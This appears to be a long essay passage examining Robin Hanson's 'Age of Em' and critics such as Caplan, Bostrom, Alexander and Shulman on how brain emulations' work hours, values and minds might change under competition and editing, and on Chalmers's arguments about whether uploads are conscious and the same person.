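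Alvanchi's thesis also contains overtime figures that are evidence against the twelve-hour day. He adapted them from a table by John Sterman, who studies how organisations behave over time. A worker who does 20 hours of overtime in one week works at 80% of normal productivity in the next, and after 40 hours of overtime productivity falls to 40%. If the normal week is 40 hours, a steady 60-hour week produces 48 hours' worth of work, but an 80-hour week produces only 32. Twelve hours a day for seven days is 84 hours, which would produce about 29 hours' worth, less than ordinary people produce in a normal week.

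Spurs offer one way around this. Walton College's *Work to Live or Live to Work* reports that people perform better on the day they work long hours but worse the next day, mainly because they lost sleep. A spur that lasts one day would give its employer the better performance and end before the decline. Employers would also benefit from saving a copy of each worker at mid-morning and starting every spur from it, because productivity in Alvanchi's model ranges from 73% of normal at 3 a.m. to 107% at 10 a.m. These figures are approximate, because Alvanchi combined a published curve with estimates from managers at the steel company.

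Ems that keep running for decades can't escape fatigue this way, so for them the twelve-hour day depends on finding very unusual people. Workaholics, which psychologists define as people who feel driven to work and guilty when they stop, may not be the right ones. ISHN's *Workaholics work harder* (2013) describes research that linked workaholism to poor job performance, mainly through mental and physical strain. An employer would do better to copy somebody who works all day because they enjoy it.

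### The age of the workforce

Employers would choose an em's stage of life as well as which person it copies. Hanson says people today are most productive at about 40 to 50. He expects most ems to be near their own peak productivity, at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries. An em's brain needn't age as a body does, but he thinks its mind would still become less flexible with experience, until younger ems could outcompete it.

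Some of his evidence comes from the economist David Galenson's work on artists, which Slate Star Codex also quotes. Galenson distinguishes experimental artists, who work by trial and error, from conceptual artists, who start with a clear idea and carry it out.

| | Best work, experimental artists | Best work, conceptual artists |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 46–52 | 24–34 |
| Novelists | 38–50 | 29–40 |
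| Film directors | 45–63 | 27–43 |

These figures suggest that the best age depends heavily on the kind of work, and that some employers would want ems in their twenties. We can infer little from them about minds of a hundred or more. Human novelists gain experience while losing health, and they peak when the loss starts to outweigh the gain. Ems would gain experience without losing health. Nobody has observed a person with a century of experience and a healthy brain, so "a few centuries" is a guess.

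The choice of age would affect values too. Hanson notes that older people are less neurotic, more trusting and more conscientious, lie less, commit fewer crimes, and prefer peace to excitement. A society of mostly minds over fifty would therefore be more settled than ours even if employers ignored character.

### Has human nature changed?

Caplan doesn't accept that people have changed as much as Hanson thinks. He writes on Econlib that he finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern fiction, and that ancient Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones. He says the same about research on other cultures. He also quotes the Roman playwright Terence, who wrote that nothing human was alien to him.

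This is reasonable evidence that modern readers can understand ancient people, but Hanson's claim was about habits and attitudes. A reader can follow a Roman slave-owner's reasoning and still be appalled by it. The old books people still read are also a biased sample, because they are the ones later generations found worth copying.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a value. Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to Hanson that people's practical values change a lot while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, stays much the same. Hanson replied that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us. In another conversation, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world, see a lot of good in it, and on reflection approve of changes such as the end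 of slavery. Hanson answered that people from the past would still be offended that we have dropped their gods, talk back to authority, neglect our elders and family lines, and put romance above duty to the family.

Hanson's list is a good answer to Caplan, because the changes on it are large even if people can still enjoy Shakespeare. It is a weaker answer to Grace, because people could disagree about every item on it and still all want affection, comfort and respect.

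Caplan's better objection doesn't depend on human nature being constant. In much of the book, Hanson argues that because humans usually do X in situation Y, ems will too. But employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a shorter post on Econlib, he calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion at all.

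Hanson's comparison with billionaires and heads of state strengthens this objection. Many such people got where they are because they wanted power or money for themselves and disliked taking orders. An employer with a million jobs to fill would want their ability without their ambition. But Hanson also expects ems to work in close teams and to need managers, and someone with no personal life may be bad at teamwork and management. Caplan is probably right about jobs one person can do alone, but less obviously right about the rest.

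### From ordinary workers to extreme ones

Hanson predicts that ems will be married, religious and extraverted, among other traits, because people with those traits tend to be more productive today. As a rough illustration, if productivity and some trait were both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the most productive thousand people out of eight billion would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. Their expected score on the trait would be 0.2 times that, or about one standard deviation above the mean. They would still vary on the trait almost as much as everybody else, and about one in seven would fall below the human average.

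So even a weak correlation among ordinary workers supports a modest prediction about the average clan if the correlation holds at the extreme, but there is little reason to assume it does. A study of a few thousand employees will almost never include anybody that exceptional, and a trait may help ordinary workers for reasons that don't apply to the best. For example, marriage might correlate with productivity because it steadies people who would otherwise drift, and the top thousand may not need steadying. Studies of exceptional people would be more useful, which gives Galenson's work on artists an advantage over Alvanchi's on steelworkers.

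The small number of originals causes another problem. A reader who reviewed Hanson's book on the site Hardcover observed that if a few hundred people supply nearly everyone, their individual peculiarities matter more than general trends. The reader also suspected that people willing to have their brains destroyed for the first scans would be unusual in other ways. A trillion ems copied from a thousand people are statistically a sample of a thousand, or fewer if some clans are much larger than others. If one clan won a tenth of all jobs, a tenth of the population would start out with its founder's religion, temper and views on marriage, whatever the results of surveys of ordinary workers.

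## What selection and editing would do to em minds

The characters of the few people first scanned would only be a starting point. Employers would keep choosing which ems to copy, and engineers would edit them. Selection can only multiply existing minds, while editing creates new ones, so the two could change em values in quite different ways.

### How fast selection works

Suppose there are two types of em, A and B, and that in each round of copying a B leaves r times as many copies as an A. If p is B's share of the population, the odds of B against A are p/(1 − p), and each round multiplies those odds by r:

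odds after n rounds = starting odds × r^n.

If one em in a hundred is a B, the odds start at 1 to 99, and if B has a 10% advantage, r = 1.1. B reaches half the population when 1.1^n = 99, which takes about 48 rounds. Another 48 rounds take it to 99%. Starting out rare delays a type less than one might expect. If B were ten thousand times rarer, at one em in a million, it would take about 145 rounds to reach half the population, which is only three times as long.

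For humans, a round is a generation of perhaps 25 years, so 48 rounds take about 1,200 years. Schools, religions and fashions change people's values many times over in that time. Ems need no childhood, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. With one round a day, B would reach half the population in seven weeks. With one round a month, it would take four years, which is longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. Two years of monthly rounds would take B from 1% to only 9%. But Hanson expects short-lived spurs to do most of the work, so employers would choose whom to copy every day or even every hour. Short rounds therefore seem more likely than long ones.

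An em that is slightly better at its job could also be copied far more often. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post *Alexander on Age of Em* imagines an edited em that does the same job with 10% less processing power. Firms would have no reason to keep the older version, so copies of that one edited em could take over a whole industry. Subsistence wages make this worse, because an em that earns only enough to pay for its hardware can't cut its price to compete. If employers made ten copies of the new em for each copy of the old one, the new em would go from 1% of the industry to about half in two rounds of copying.

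The formula applies only if copies keep their type. Suppose instead that 1% of Bs turn into As each round, perhaps because they get sick of the work. With a 10% advantage, B would then level off at 89% of the population. If more than about 9% of Bs turned into As each round, B would never spread. Employers could prevent much of this switching by restoring a copy saved before the em got sick of the work, which no employer of humans can do.

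### What competition could do without editing

In 1994, Hanson described how the values of uploads would change as wages fell. They would change very quickly at first, because investors would look for the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values and lend money to their copies. Soon most uploads would have the values of those few people. Investors would then have nobody more extreme to find, and values could change only as fast as individual uploads aged or adapted to their circumstances.

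Selection without editing can fill the world with copies of the most work-loving person anyone has scanned, but it can't produce somebody who loves work more than that person ever could. Hanson thought copies might add some variety themselves. He says identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and a member of a million-copy family might try even harder to be different.

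Hanson expected the upload lineages that lasted to be those that got the best long-term return on all their spending, including spending on leisure. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow for a while and then run out of money, and one that copied itself too cautiously would lose ground to its rivals. He therefore didn't expect uploads to become as poor or as numerous as possible. The surviving lineages would give up "frills", meaning consumption that does too little for productivity, and keep the rest.

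Bostrom fears that selection among uploads could eliminate most of what people value. People enjoy jokes, love, games, art, dancing, sport and conversation for their own sake. Bostrom accepts that these tastes helped our ancestors to reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will help anyone in a world of uploads. In the scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest minds do repetitive, high-intensity work without stopping to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. These workers may be conscious, but their lives contain almost none of what makes human lives worth having.

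Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution will reliably keep producing better things because it has produced good things so far. Even if intelligent life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where life began, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the other planets and see a long history of progress. That history is therefore weak evidence that the process is reliable.

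He also argues that present human behaviour is a poor guide, because our desires haven't adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anybody does. The Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman. Given enough time, attitudes like theirs would spread through a human population too, and fast copying would only make this happen sooner.

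Bostrom has several doubts about the hope that art and play would survive among uploads as a form of showing off. A peacock's tail advertises its health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and wit and music may do the same for people. But much of the display in nature is for attracting mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads may also have easier ways to prove their worth, just as lenders today would rather see a bank statement than a Rolex. And some displays have no value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

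The point about easier proof is especially strong for ems. A firm could run a copy of an applicant for a trial week to see whether she is clever and easy to work with, so it wouldn't need to judge her by her jokes.

*Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists some reasons ems might enjoy their work. Employers would tend to pick people who like working, happiness may help people work harder, and ems would escape some present causes of misery, such as injury. Of these, only the effect of happiness on effort gives employers a lasting reason to keep ems happy, and that reason disappears if miserable ems are equally productive.

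Hanson takes the argument further in *On Evolved Values*, where he predicts that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants, and will know it. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. People now have a mess of habits and desires that used to lead to children, but few of them want descendants as such. In a world that keeps changing, a mind that knows it is trying to have descendants has an advantage over one that relies on old habits, because it can work out how to have them in each new situation. The prediction is about the distant future and probably doesn't apply to ems copied from a thousand people over a year or two, unless one of the thousand already thinks this way.

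If competition rewards those who plan furthest ahead, it might also reward altruists. An em that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to work, save and multiply as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument, which *Should we expect the future to be good* reconstructs in three steps: people who care about the long term will come to have disproportionate influence over the future, they share Christiano's values, and so the future will probably be good by those values. The paper disputes every step and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

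Christiano's argument is a useful corrective to the idea that only selfish or joyless minds can win. Its weak point, at least for ems, is that the altruists have to put off spending on happiness, because they would lose ground to rivals who are still investing. They would have to wait until there is nothing left to compete for, and still want the same things after what could feel to them like centuries of work.

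### What editing would add

Editing would let employers go beyond the combinations of traits found in the original humans. An employer who couldn't find a person with the right mixture of talent and devotion could edit a talented em to be more devoted.

Alexander thinks the first edits would copy the effects of drugs that people already take. His review on Slate Star Codex notes that stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil help people concentrate, and that their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to health. An em has no body to harm, and engineers could limit the effect to selected parts of the brain and switch it off at will. Alexander therefore expects employers to keep all their workers on an improved version all the time. If an em drafting a contract started to wonder about philosophy, its employer could increase the dose instead of ending the em. Alexander also says that a high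 enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, so he expects an edit that does the same almost as soon as ems exist.

Alexander's most alarming example is control of the brain's reward centre. Surgeons can already stimulate it with electrodes, and in an em a line of code would do the same. An em that controlled its own reward could feel wonderful whenever it liked and might lose interest in holidays. If its employer had control, the em could come to want nothing except its current task. He thinks this is a more abject condition than slavery. Hanson's argument that slavery would bring in little profit doesn't address this case, because the employer would gain from more devoted work, and paying the em a wage wouldn't reduce that gain.

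In 1994, Hanson suggested that people might change uploads' values by crude methods, including the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerun each experiment from the same starting point. He didn't recommend this, but he thought someone would do it if it worked. He hoped that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. That hope is reasonable if employers only need workers willing to accept low pay, since some people already are. It is less reasonable if each gain in focus lets one clan undersell another, because employers will then want more focus than any human has.

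In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that most human traits exist because they are useful. He writes that breaks make people more productive whether or not they are motivated, so removing the wish for a break wouldn't remove the need. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a concentrating mind misses. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson expects engineers to "repair, reform, and repurpose" such traits rather than discard them.

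Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still found time to write long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson doubts that drugs to make him forget sex and stop daydreaming would have made him much more productive. Alexander is the sort of person that people in an em economy would want to copy largely unchanged.

This reply is strong for psychiatrists, managers and researchers but much weaker for spurs. A spur that will end in an hour doesn't need friends at the office or ideas about next year's products. An employer could therefore leave the long-lived em unedited, with its daydreams and marriage intact, and increase the focus of each spur just after copying it. Hanson could then be right about the ems that employers keep for years, while Alexander could be right about most of the hours that ems live through. Hanson also limits his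 reply to the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances.

Even the repaired traits might change a good deal. If a firm found that affection between colleagues raised output, it would have a reason to keep that affection and to direct it at whichever colleagues were on the current project, so an em's employer would influence whom it loved.

### Minds in pieces

Bostrom's other scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", involves much deeper changes than mind tweaks. Neuroscientists learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard are easier to combine, so they earn more. An upload then sees little reason to know arithmetic when it can hire an arithmetic module for an hour. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Some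 uploads prefer to do these things for themselves, but more efficient competitors gradually replace them.

This process could end in a society made entirely of modules and huge networks of modules, richer and cleverer than ours but containing no one whose welfare matters. We don't usually think that a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain by cutting it out, or that a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. Bostrom doesn't object to machines as such, since he sees no basic moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon. He fears a world where none of the machines are the kind whose welfare matters.

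The scenario depends on whether minds can be split into modules that still work efficiently. A language module may work well only with the memory it developed with, in which case the best unit to sell would be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident in it. Human minds may be the best design only for creatures whose brains can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data. Hanson places the splitting and merging of minds at the end of the upload era, because it requires people to understand how brains are organised at a high level. On that view, outsourcing is a danger for the period after ems.

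It also matters whether people would notice the loss while it was happening. If a single edit removed consciousness, and scientists had a reliable test for consciousness, most people would probably refuse the edit and could try to ban it. Without a test, nobody would know that anything had gone. (Whether ems would be conscious in the first place is a separate question.)

The harder case is a gradual loss. An em might be able to give up 0.1% of whatever makes its life worth living in exchange for 10% more copies. If it wants more lives like its own to exist, it might sensibly accept. But once its rivals make the same trade, its share of the economy returns to what it was, and everyone has lost 0.1%. After about 700 such trades, half of what they valued is gone. No em has made an obviously stupid decision at any stage, and one that refused to trade would have dropped out of the market early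 on.

### An economy that serves nobody

Alexander suspects that the economy could end up without a purpose. In his Slate Star Codex review, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a design algorithm and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Banks whose only goal is to increase their own value replace the human shareholders. Other companies replace the customers, buying batteries for the lorries that carry their raw materials. Each step makes business sense, but the economy ends up producing an immense amount that benefits nobody.

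Alexander places the em economy partway along this road, since it keeps human minds but removes some of their human features. Once employers made full use of focus drugs and reward control, he would see almost no interesting difference between ems and robots. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, because they wouldn't do anything interesting with their consciousness. Hanson thinks this shows a prejudice in favour of leisure, which he finds odd in someone who works as hard as Alexander.

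After readers questioned the ownerless economy, Alexander partly retreated in a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*. He reasons that the first companies have to sell to people and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of demand should end with a human. Every chain of ownership should also end with a human, since humans put up the first money.

He thought of two ways the chains could break. A company that makes mining robots from steel might trade forever with a company that uses mining robots to produce steel. Or a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the final customer, each serving the next slightly wrongly, until the mine's work had little to do with what anybody wanted. His real-world example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't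 sure whose needs that would serve.

Ordinary ems would be an obstacle to an ownerless economy because they are customers as well as workers. An em with money left after paying for its hardware might spend it on music. The economy would stop serving ems only if editing left them with no wants beyond their work, making all their purchases in effect business expenses. Even then, it would serve its human owners as long as they kept their property. Competition for jobs alone would not cause either change. Removing ems' other wants would take deep editing, and dispossessing the human owners would take theft, war or a change in the law.

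### Losing ground without dying out

Bostrom calls people who keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake eudaemonic agents. He points out that competitors could beat them in two ways. The eudaemonic agents might lose everything they own and die out, or carry on comfortably while their share of the world shrinks towards nothing. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and double it every two months, while their competitors double theirs every month. After a year the eudaemonic agents are 64 times richer but own 1.5% of the total.

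Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He objects to joyless workers only when they leave eudaemonic agents with less in total. If unconscious robots produce wealth that eudaemonic agents end up owning, he thinks everyone who matters is better off.

One remedy would be to stop such competitors from appearing. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, because a computer can check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change by learning, growing up, meeting new ideas and acquiring new abilities, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. A ban would also miss the people alive now who would happily give up their leisure to multiply. Bostrom suggests a precaution for individuals, which he calls a safety pact. Before editing itself,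 an upload makes a copy and gives that copy the power to reverse the edit if it disapproves of the result. This looks useful, but an upload that skipped it would save time and hardware.

Bostrom puts more hope in changing economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise whole, human-like minds. In the selection model above, a type with a 10% advantage stops spreading if a tax cuts its copying by a little over 9%, because r then falls below 1. Larger advantages need larger taxes, and stopping an em that could displace a whole industry would take something close to a ban.

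Bostrom argues that people who value play and art might fail to sustain them without a tax, because competitors might rob these people or capture the government, and their own values might change over time. They also face a free-rider problem. A million people may all want happy, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

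A national tax would be as fragile as a national cap on copying, and a country's leaders might drop it before their country began to fall behind its rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a moral code that nearly everyone helped enforce. He acknowledges that creating one might raise the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

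He also considers what would happen without a singleton. If a general war broke out, eudaemonic agents wouldn't necessarily all be on the losing side. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents could bargain for good terms with the eventual winners. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and everyone would have suffered through a war to reach it.

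Hanson doubts that a world government would end selection. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that if a government decided who could reproduce, the people best at winning its favour would have the most descendants. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's subsidy. If the government paid ems to play, ems that played for the money would soon appear, and inspectors would have to tell real enjoyment from pretence. Looking inside an em's mind might help, but only if someone knew what enjoyment looked like there. Hanson thinks the only real escape is to stop evolution or nearly stop it, but he expects a civilisation that did so to decay, and he doesn't think escaping selection would be worth that.

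A government might prefer to wait and act only against types that had become common. Whether this is safe depends on the size of a type's advantage. A type that starts at one in a million with a 10% advantage takes about 97 rounds to reach 1% of the population and 48 more to reach half. If a round lasts a month, regulators have plenty of warning. But if employers prefer the new type by ten to one, it goes from 1% to half in two rounds, and regulators would probably need to be ems themselves to respond in time.

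### Groups that could freeze their values

In the cases described so far, values changed because individuals drifted or because employers copied some types more than others. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how ems could keep their values from changing. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

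To build one, the group would give copies of an em psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect their software directly. It would save a copy that proved loyal and make its workers from that state. Each worker would do its job for a short time, then agree to be deleted before experience could change its mind, and a fresh copy would replace it. In the selection model, this brings the rate at which Bs turn into As close to zero.

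Shulman thinks that ordinary attitudes could make people willing to do this. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even an em that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty. An em that is about to become two copies and cares about both equally will get more of what it wants if each copy also cares about the other.

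A group of ems willing to be deleted could learn very fast. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, make the best one the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could test edits in the same way. Shulman expects most edits to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so a group that objected to deleting failed copies would make much slower progress. This suggests that selection would favor the clans least troubled by what they were doing to copies of themselves, because they would improve fastest.

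A superorganism could also keep more of the profit from an improved em, because its members would share the same goals and could all choose to limit copying. Other owners would need patents and courts to prevent unlimited copying, which would otherwise compete the profit away.

His most chilling example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy completely but loses 90% of its own population in the retaliation. People who care about their own survival would dread this, but a superorganism would see the losses as much like an ordinary day's deletions and could replace them using the captured resources. If its numbers doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

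The same loyalty could make the world safer. For hostile countries that agree to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other's inspectors, Shulman proposes joint teams of copies from both sides, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. Any member could warn the world of a violation, and messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would erase any military secrets they had learned. Arrangements like this could together form a singleton, which would offer a way out of the competition that worries Bostrom.

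With enough hardware, a government could assign one incorruptible em copy to watch each resident. Shulman says this could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Such a system would lock in the values its police started with, so it matters a great deal when this happens. Before a singleton exists, competition would push clans to adopt edits that raised output at some risk of insanity or changed values. A singleton formed after a long period of this might preserve the results forever. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care.

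Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates both the benefits of shared values and how easily a group could get them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that winners in nature and business often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. The cells of one brain share aims more than the members of a species do, and teammates share them more than citizens of a nation do. He thinks Shulman assumes that a mind's values are like a small file, which a group could store in every member with little effort. Hanson isn't convinced that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. When copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

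Returning to a single saved copy avoids that expense, but the group then loses what its members have learned. Suppose a thousand copies each get better at a different job. It may be impossible to combine all their improvements in one mind, and the em that is best on average could be worse at every job than that job's specialist. Hanson also thinks that making ems extremely loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have been fitting people into loyal teams for a very long time.

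Hanson would rather rely on contracts. An em could agree before it was copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. Some selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks it would be much weaker than the selection needed for total devotion to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and applying those rights within a clan would cost little more. He concedes that workers copied from the same intensely trained em would share values and so coordinate a bit better. He expects this to produce organisations somewhat larger than today's, but not on the scale of a civilisation.

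A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* adds that a superorganism needs members who put the group first, though they can disagree about everything else. Shared values alone are not enough, because if every em in a group thinks the individual is paramount, they all share that value but none of them will sacrifice itself.

Hanson seems right about most of the economy, where courts can enforce contracts and firms profit from what their workers learn. His reply is weaker for soldiers, inspectors and police. No court has authority over two countries at war. A guard's employer also loses relatively little by resetting the guard every evening, since the job requires reliability more than invention. An em society might therefore have a police force whose values never changed, even while other workers' values varied and drifted.

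### Which losses need only competition

The main losses discussed here require different things to happen, and each has its own reason for doubt.

| What ems might lose | What it would take | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure that doesn't pay for itself | Free copying and subsistence wages | Rest and hobbies may pay for themselves more often than employers think |
| Art and play as ends in themselves | The same, plus cheaper ways to prove one's worth | Patient altruists may compete just as well |
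| Sexual and romantic desire | Mostly editing | These desires help people form relationships |
| Any wish beyond the current task | Editing of focus and reward | It could spoil the judgement of long-lived ems |
| Consciousness | Splitting minds into parts, well beyond mind tweaks | Human-sized minds may be the most efficient units |
| The ability to change their values | Resets to a saved state, and central control to impose them worldwide | The group stops learning |

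Competition alone would be enough to cause the first of these losses, and perhaps the second, even if nobody intended them, nobody invented anything beyond emulation, and mind tweaks were banned. But the resulting minds would still be human. Some people today work nearly all the time, care little for art and are glad to be alive, and the em economy would contain many more people like them.

Editing could take ems outside the human range. Competition would still drive this, since a clan that refused a useful edit would lose work to one that accepted it. However, edits are specific enough to ban, and governments would have some time to write the ban while engineers were still learning how to make the edits. They would have less time to protect leisure, because wages would start to fall as soon as the first good workers agreed to be copied.

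## Whether an emulation continues the person

Even if a government banned edits, so that every em was a faithful copy of somebody's brain, three questions about each em would remain open. Is it conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that em? Is it the same person as the original? Does it have the original's values?

Whether an emulation keeps the person's values is the easiest question to answer with a yes. A person's values show in what she chooses, what she will give up for something else, and how she argues when challenged. A successful emulation would, by definition, do all this as she would. If she would refuse to lie to a customer, so would her emulation. To predict what a society of emulations would do, we only need to know how they would choose, even if really caring about honesty requires feeling something, as some people will argue.

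An em could have the original's values without being the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would want everything he wants, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. An em could also have the original's values without being conscious, if a machine can reproduce everything a brain does without feeling anything.

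Identity is a matter of life and death for somebody deciding whether to be scanned, but consciousness matters most for judging a whole em world. If ems are conscious but are not their originals, the world contains a huge number of new people whose pleasures and miseries count. If they are not conscious, nobody enjoys the holidays or suffers through the twelve-hour days, and it's hard to see how any em's life could go well or badly.

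### Whether ems would be conscious

Nobody has an accepted theory of why brains produce consciousness or an instrument that detects it. Chalmers illustrates the problem with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, an engineer who could inspect every number in an em's brain model could predict what the em would say about a sunset without knowing whether it had any conscious experience of it.

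Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a computer organised in the right way could be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody can explain how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons, and he knows of no difference in principle that would favour neurons. A biological theorist could fairly reply that the evidence still favours neurons, because each of us knows of one conscious brain and no conscious computer.

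His main argument starts from a perfect upload, which has a computing element for every neuron and any other part of the brain that matters. Each element gives the same outputs as the original part for the same inputs. This assumes that a computer can calculate what each part does. Suppose surgeons replace a living person's neurons with these elements one at a time. Each new element sends its neighbours the signals they would have received anyway, so the person talks and behaves exactly as before. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay.

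If consciousness vanished when the surgeons replaced one part, they could rerun the operation and replace that part in ten smaller steps. Either the loss would be spread over several steps, which is fading, or it would happen at one step, which they could divide again. If the loss stayed sudden however small the steps became, it would have to depend on a single neuron or something smaller, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely.

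If consciousness faded during a gradual upload, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while still describing colours and music as well as ever. She would believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious mind could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness would remain throughout, so the complete upload would be conscious too.

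A biological theorist will probably object to the fading stage of the argument. The surgeons chose parts that guarantee the same reports, so the person's insistence that all is well proves nothing about her experience. Some people blinded by brain damage also insist that they can see, but unlike the half-replaced person, they walk into furniture. To reject the argument, one has to accept that somebody could reason perfectly well, notice everything around her and still be wrong about most of her own experience, which is possible but strange.

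If the argument works, consciousness is what Chalmers calls an organisational invariant, a property that any two systems share if their parts interact in the same pattern. Being a computer is such a property, since a simulated computer really computes, but wetness is not, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers also concludes from a related argument that the upload's experiences would be of the same kind as the original's, so red would look the same to both.

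The argument applies most directly to perfect copies. Actual ems would be approximations, and mind tweaks would change the pattern on purpose. It would be odd if a small copying error, or a tweak as mild as the effect of a cup of coffee, removed consciousness, but the more an em differed from its original, the less the argument would support the claim that it was conscious.

### Whether the em is the same person

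Chalmers calls the view that an upload is the same person as the original "optimistic" and the view that it isn't "pessimistic". People who think a person survives only if her brain or body does are usually pessimists. People who think survival consists in the right kind of psychological continuity, such as lasting memories and mental states that cause later ones, are more often optimists. On a third view, a person survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to her, so whether she survives as her upload depends on what other later beings exist.

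The case for pessimism starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Suppose a machine uploads Dave, so that there is now a BioDave, with Dave's body, and a DigiDave in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. So DigiDave isn't Dave. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain, and it seems odd that somebody else's death could make him Dave. If it couldn't, Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

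The case for optimism again relies on gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same job. He seems to survive each month's replacement, and if each month's Dave is the same person as the last, the wholly artificial Dave at month 100 is the original. The process could also take hours or seconds instead of years, and it's hard to find a speed at which it would start to kill him. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limiting case of speeding it up.

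An opponent could say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave slowly dies over the hundred months. But brains also replace their own matter over the years, and few people believe that this slowly kills them. Chalmers thinks pessimists do better to argue that a person survives gradual uploading, but not instant uploading, because the intermediate stages preserve identity. Similarly, a ship seems to remain the same ship if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built in another dock is a second ship.

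He is fairly confident that gradual uploading would preserve him, especially if he stayed conscious throughout. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading too, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to do it. Present scanning methods are not at all gradual, so the first ems may fall under the case he is less sure about.

A person may not need an unbroken stream of consciousness to survive. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop her circulation for a while, and her brain's electrical activity can stop too. Long-term memories can survive this, as Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) point out in *What are memories made of?*, and nobody thinks that a new person wakes up afterwards. So an em may also survive being paused. This doesn't show that people survive destructive scanning, because the surgical patient keeps her brain.

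### What copying adds

Copying makes the question of identity harder. If two ems were both identical to the woman who was scanned, they would be identical to each other. But one may be drafting a contract while the other is asleep, and an employer can end one without ending the other, so they are two people, and at most one of them can be her. When a firm starts a thousand copies from the same file at the same moment, there is no reason to pick any particular one, even on the closest-connection view, because all thousand are equally close.

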